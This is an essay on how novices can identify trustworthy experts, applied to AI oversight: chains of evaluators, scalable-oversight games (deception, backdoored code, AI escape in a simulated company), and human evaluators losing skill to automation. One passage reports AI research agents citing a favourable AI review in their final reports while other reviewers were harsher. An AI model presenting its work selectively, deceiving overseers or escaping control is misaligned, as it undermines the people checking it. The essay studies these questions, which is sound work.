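Some proposals for supervising AI build a chain of evaluators on purpose. People directly check only the first system, which is a little more capable than they are. Once they trust it, it helps them check a somewhat stronger one, and so on. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes one version, recursive reward modelling, in which models trained to predict human preferences give feedback to other models, and increasingly capable reward models help train increasingly powerful systems.

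If each of ten links is right 95% of the time, independently of the others, and nobody catches errors later, the whole chain is right

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%

of the time. To keep the whole chain at 95%, each link would have to be right about 99.5% of the time. If later checks caught half of all errors, the chain would be right about 78% of the time.

The links may not fail independently. If all ten systems fail on the same questions, the chain fails on only 5% of questions, and if no two fail on the same question, it fails on 50%. Shared mistakes therefore make a chain fail less often, although they make a panel of judges less useful. They also make the chain's failures harder to notice, because no link disagrees with any other. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) warns that AI agents that monitor other agents face the same risks as the agents they monitor.

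Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how success changes with the gap in ability. They had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to stop an opponent from deceiving it or escaping its control. They then gave each model Elo ratings, the system that chess players use, in which

chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating) / 400))

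An overseer rated 400 points below its opponent wins about one game in eleven. Engels and colleagues fitted curves relating each model's rating in a game to its general ability, measured by its score on a public leaderboard. They used these curves to calculate how often a chain of overseers, with the best number of steps for each game, would succeed in overseeing a system 400 points more capable than the first overseer.

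| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the hidden killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Debate | Choose the correct side | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw that the opponent has put into a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

A judge who flipped a coin would be right 50% of the time in Debate, so the figure for that game is less impressive than it looks next to the others. In the other three games, the estimates fall further as the gap grows.

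Adding steps to a chain of evaluators helps only where checking is much easier than deceiving. Suppose that general ability improves both sides' play equally, and that a game gives an overseer a 1,000-point advantage over an equally capable opponent. Against an opponent 1,200 points more capable, the overseer is 200 points behind and succeeds 24% of the time. Splitting the gap into six steps of 200 points would put every overseer 800 points ahead, so each step would succeed 99% of the time and the whole chain 94%. In a game that favors neither side, a single overseer facing a 400-point gap succeeds 9% of the time, and splitting the gap into two equal steps reduces this to 6%, because both steps must succeed.

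Engels and colleagues projected the figures from single contests and never ran a chain. They warn that real steps may depend on one another in ways that reduce or worsen errors. The games were also simple, and the models deceived only because they were instructed to. In Backdoor Code, more capable models were better at writing backdoors that worked, but no better at hiding a working one from the overseer. Models that learn to hide their flaws could do much better against an overseer than these did.

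### Does trust rest on anything?

Nguyen ends the regress with planes and reactors, which are easy cases because nobody disputes that they work. Levy is concerned with lasting disputes, such as those over climate change, in which both sides have people with doctorates and answers to every objection. He argues that in such a dispute a novice needs expertise to apply any of Goldman's five criteria. Clever debaters can pass for experts, and the two sides disagree about what counts as a success. His reasons for rejecting the other criteria are these:

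- Agreement among experts: most climate scientists agree, but dissenters call this groupthink. Every scientist depends on others, so dependence alone proves nothing. A biologist with no special knowledge of evolutionary theory still rightly doubts a hypothesis that conflicts with it. How much deference is healthy varies even within a discipline, and Levy thinks that only people who know the field can judge it. Citation counts don't help, because researchers may ignore a dissenter for being wrong or for being an outsider.
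- Appraisal by other experts: the novice has to choose the appraisers. A meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, can overstate an effect because unsuccessful studies often go unpublished.
- Credentials: both sides have them. Frederick Seitz, an ally of the people Levy calls merchants of doubt, had been president of the US National Academy of Sciences. Dissenters also found their own institutions and award their own prizes.
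- Interests: some climate sceptics have money at stake, but climate scientists depend on grants. Their defenders reply that anyone who overturned the consensus would win enormous rewards. Levy answers that doing so would take years of work and the help of other laboratories, and that financial and social pressure could prevent it. He doesn't think that climate scientists are as compromised as their opponents, only that a novice can't establish this.

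Levy concludes that people use the criteria to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts the well-known universities trusts the people they appoint, and someone who trusts a dissident institute trusts its prizewinners. Both may apply the criteria with equal care and still trust different experts, because they started by trusting different institutions. On this view, a person who starts by trusting the right institutions can gain knowledge from experts, but the criteria can't show him that those institutions are the right ones. Levy would rather change people's surroundings than their reasoning. When buyers in growing towns no longer knew the sellers personally, regulators and trade associations took over some of the vouching for goods, and he thinks sources of information need something similar.

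He supports this with an analogy to what philosophers call epistemic trespassing, in which experts use their own judgment to settle questions in someone else's field, as when a specialist in the evolution of viruses decides whether lockdowns did more good than harm. Trespassers are usually unreliable. If experts can't judge well outside their own fields, novices presumably do no better, so a novice who realises that he reached a verdict using his own judgment has a reason to give it up.

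The analogy fits a novice who tries to work out whether a scientific consensus is groupthink, but not a passenger who notices that her plane has landed, because she can do so without settling any question in aeronautics. Levy replies, as he does about track records, that disputes end early when results are this easy to read.

The history of inoculation suggests that a dispute can outlast evidence that outsiders are able to understand, because people ignore the evidence or have reasons to resist it. In the 1720s James Jurin, secretary of the Royal Society in London, collected reports of deaths from smallpox and from inoculation. About one in fifty of the inoculated died, compared with well over one in ten of those who caught smallpox naturally. A courtier could have understood these figures, although he would have had to trust the reports and ask whether the inoculated had been healthier to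 begin with. The Paris Faculty of Medicine was still fighting over inoculation four decades later.

Levy also makes the two sides of a dispute look more alike than they need be. Accusations of bias on both sides cancel out only if they are equally well founded. He is right that the novice needs some ground for weighing them, usually trust in somebody. But trust in one side may rest, through a few intermediaries, on forecasts that came true or machines that work, while trust in the other rests only on a founder's word. Levy's conclusion is much harder to reject when trust in either side rests on nothing an outsider could check.

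### Cognitive islands

Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, calls a field of this kind a cognitive island. It meets two conditions:

1. It is subtle, meaning that it has no test of expertise whose result an ordinary adult could read.
2. It is isolated, meaning that it has no links to other fields that have such a test.

Number theory and particle physics are subtle, but engineers use them, so they aren't isolated. Morality and art seem to be both subtle and isolated. People with bad values won't recognize good moral advice, and a jazz critic's mistake won't cause a failure that outsiders would notice, such as a bridge collapse. Nguyen suggests calling a field that outsiders can check only with difficulty, such as high finance, a "cognitive swamp", and cites Millgram's view that this difficulty helps explain the mortgage crash. Millgram thinks that every academic discipline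 is at least subtle. As evidence, he describes how a university dean can't judge candidates for a post outside his own field and has to rely on the department, whose members often just count a candidate's publications.

The philosopher Michael Cholbi has drawn a bleak conclusion about morality. A moral novice can't recognise a moral expert, and an expert doesn't need one, so nobody can make use of moral expertise. This is the recognition version of the shared-capacity claim, with the further claim that those who could meet its requirement have no need to. Nguyen replies that hardly anyone is a complete novice in morals and nobody is a perfect expert. People who are partly competent can find help in several ways:

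- A friend may reach the same judgments faster. A teacher who has to decide today whether to report a student's plagiarism can rely on a colleague who usually sees at once what takes the teacher a month.
- A friend may be sound where the advice-seeker has a blind spot. If Jed is sensible about most moral questions, someone who knows that his own jokes tend to cause offence has reason to believe Jed about a Halloween costume.
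- Friends can confirm a judgment that someone is unsure of, such as whether a spouse's remark was cruel. Even their silence is some evidence, if they would have spoken up about bad behaviour.

In each of these cases the advice-seeker first identifies the adviser by agreement. Every disagreement might then seem to count against the adviser, but Nguyen answers that people can still find someone better than themselves by also considering how they came to agree. A student has good reason to think that an academic adviser sees more than he does if the adviser keeps producing arguments that make his earlier views look naive. The same is true of a friend who explains the student's intuitions better than he can, or who points out details in a painting that he missed and then finds important.

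Nguyen thinks an island can't have a public licence, a way of picking out experts that all sides accept. He follows Sarah McGrath, who observes that moral vision has no equivalent of an eye test. Conservatives and liberals would choose different moral experts, so they can't settle their disputes by asking one.

### How an echo chamber runs away

Nguyen's methods all rely on the advice-seeker's own judgment, which may be bad. A racist can also find someone who reaches his conclusions faster, explains his intuitions better and points out what he had overlooked. Nguyen says that a person risks a runaway echo chamber when he relies on experts to check his views, uses those same views to choose the experts, and has no independent test that would expose a failure.

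Suppose moral questions have yes-or-no answers and people's errors are independent. Anna answers 60% of the questions correctly and Ben 40%. Each chooses the adviser who agrees with them more often, then adopts that adviser's views.

1. Both meet one adviser who is right 70% of the time and another who is right 30% of the time. Anna agrees with the better adviser on 54% of questions and with the worse one on 46%. Ben's figures are the other way round. Anna's accuracy rises to 70%, and Ben's falls to 30%.
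2. Both then meet advisers who are right 90% and 10% of the time. Anna agrees with the better one on 66% of questions and Ben agrees with the worse one on 66%. She ends at 90% and he ends at 10%.

Anna and Ben have had the same experience. Each found an adviser who agreed with them a little more often than not, learned from that adviser, and then found another who agreed with them more often still. Ben could not tell from those agreement rates that he was getting worse, whereas in medicine he would have seen his patients start dying.

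Nobody in this story is lazy or dishonest. Nguyen contrasts it with the echo chambers that Kathleen Hall Jamieson and Joseph Cappella describe around the American broadcasters Rush Limbaugh and Fox News, where both worked to make listeners distrust other sources. Resisting propaganda would not help Ben, since he met and heard both advisers.

A person might try to escape his own bad judgment about whom to trust by giving everyone's opinion equal weight. Nguyen discusses computer models by Bert Baumgaertner in which people let everyone influence them without first screening for reliability. This led them towards the truth only if confident people were more often right. Otherwise, the most deeply entrenched beliefs spread. Nguyen sees no good way out, because the person would have to stop trusting that judgment.

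Morality may be less isolated than he supposes. People defend many moral views with factual claims that anyone can check, such as that a group doesn't mind how others treat it. Outsiders can also spot contradictions. Such checks could have caught some of Ben's errors, but a consistent, well-informed scoundrel would pass them.

### Hume's true judges

David Hume addressed the same problem in art in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757). Hume held that the standard of taste is the joint verdict of true judges, critics who have good sense, a delicate taste, long practice, wide experience comparing works and no prejudice. He then asked about such critics, "By what marks are they to be known?", and admitted that the question was embarrassing.

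He answers that these are questions of fact. People who disagree about a poem can still investigate whether a critic has practised, or has a stake in the poet's success. He illustrates delicacy of taste with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste wine from a barrel. Both call it good, but one detects a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron, and everyone laughs at them. When the barrel is empty, an old key on a leather thong turns up at the bottom.

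The people who laughed had no palate for wine, but they could see the key. So even in matters of taste, an outsider can test at least one of the abilities that Hume requires. But the key doesn't show that the wine was good, and an outsider would still need some reason to think that people who can detect a key are also better at judging quality.

Hume also trusted the test of time, observing that Homer still pleased readers in Paris and London as he had in Athens and Rome. That is evidence only to the extent that later readers judged for themselves instead of repeating what their schoolmasters had told them. He thought one could refute a bad critic by showing him a principle at work in poems he already admired, and then showing that it applied to the poem he had misjudged. This resembles the case of Nguyen's student, who comes to prefer his adviser's arguments, and it has the same weakness,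 because it works only on a critic who admires some of the right poems to begin with.

### Research that its own authors had to judge

Scientific research gets an outside test in the long run, because later work that builds on a false result tends to fail. But journals, funders and AI developers have to judge it long before then. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) studied how well AI systems do research that no automatic test can score, so they needed evaluators with unusual knowledge. They took the central questions of two unpublished machine learning papers and gave an AI agent, running Claude Opus 4.8, six days and $3,000 of model use to answer each. Researchers who wrote the original papers, and had spent months on the same questions, then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

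They rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but had tested their ideas on small or artificial data and abandoned the best ones within hours. In one paper, the agent tried a few signals that might have solved the problem, found that none worked, and concluded that no signal could, which the reviewer called proof by example.

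AI reviewers found many of the same faults as the human experts. The agents' own review system never recommended acceptance, but it mostly gave a "weak reject" to papers that the experts rejected outright. It also listed the most serious objections among trivial ones. An outside AI reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents cited that recommendation in their final reports, although every other reviewer had been much harsher. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that two bad papers can't show whether AI reviewers recognise quality or reject everything.

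The human verdicts have weaknesses too. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. The core team discloses that some of its members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. Still, one reviewer was certain of his verdict and the other was confident. A run with a second model on one of the questions also produced most of the same failures.

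Ordinary peer review would have been a poor substitute. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. So people with general expertise in a field can still judge its papers unreliably. Kirgis and colleagues got more confident verdicts from people who had already worked on the question, but that is impossible for questions nobody has worked on. It is also unclear whether an author would recognise a paper better than their own.

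### When evaluators stop practising

These reviewers could judge the agents' work because they had recently done such work. If AI systems take over the work, fewer people will have done it. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article, argues that human oversight therefore gets weaker as systems improve. Its example is a hypothetical lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI and gradually gets worse at noticing what a contract leaves out.

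The article's main evidence is about something slightly different, because the people studied may have had the skill to judge and failed to use it. It cites flight-simulator studies in which pilots overlooked problems that the automation had missed, or followed its faulty prompts, with error rates of around 55% even where they could have checked. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues found the same thing among radiologists in 2023. They showed 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, the radiologists were right about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right only about 20% of the time and the most experienced about 45%. Experience gave some protection, but even the most experienced did far worse with a wrong suggestion than with a right one.

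A study of colonoscopy comes closer to measuring lost skill. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared examinations that doctors did without AI before and after four Polish centres began using it to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before the change and 22.4% after it. The study wasn't randomised, so the patients or the doctors' workload may also have changed. But a drop is what one would expect if the doctors had got used to AI's help.

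Some skills fade faster than others. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly a simulator with varying amounts of automation switched off. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the plane by hand fairly well. They had much more trouble keeping track of where they were, working out the next step and recognising that an instrument had failed. Evaluators need these mental skills more than the manual ones, because they have to notice when something has gone wrong.

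Even a moderate loss of accuracy means an evaluator has to check more answers. By the earlier arithmetic, an evaluator whose accuracy falls from 80% to 70% needs about 258 answers from each source, instead of 106, to tell a 90%-accurate source from a 60%-accurate one. He also has to work out his own answer to every question.

The World Economic Forum article recommends that people who oversee AI regularly practise without it, as pilots have to fly without autopilot. This practice would also show how much skill they had lost. Budzyń and colleagues could detect the fall at the Polish centres only because those centres still did some examinations without AI.
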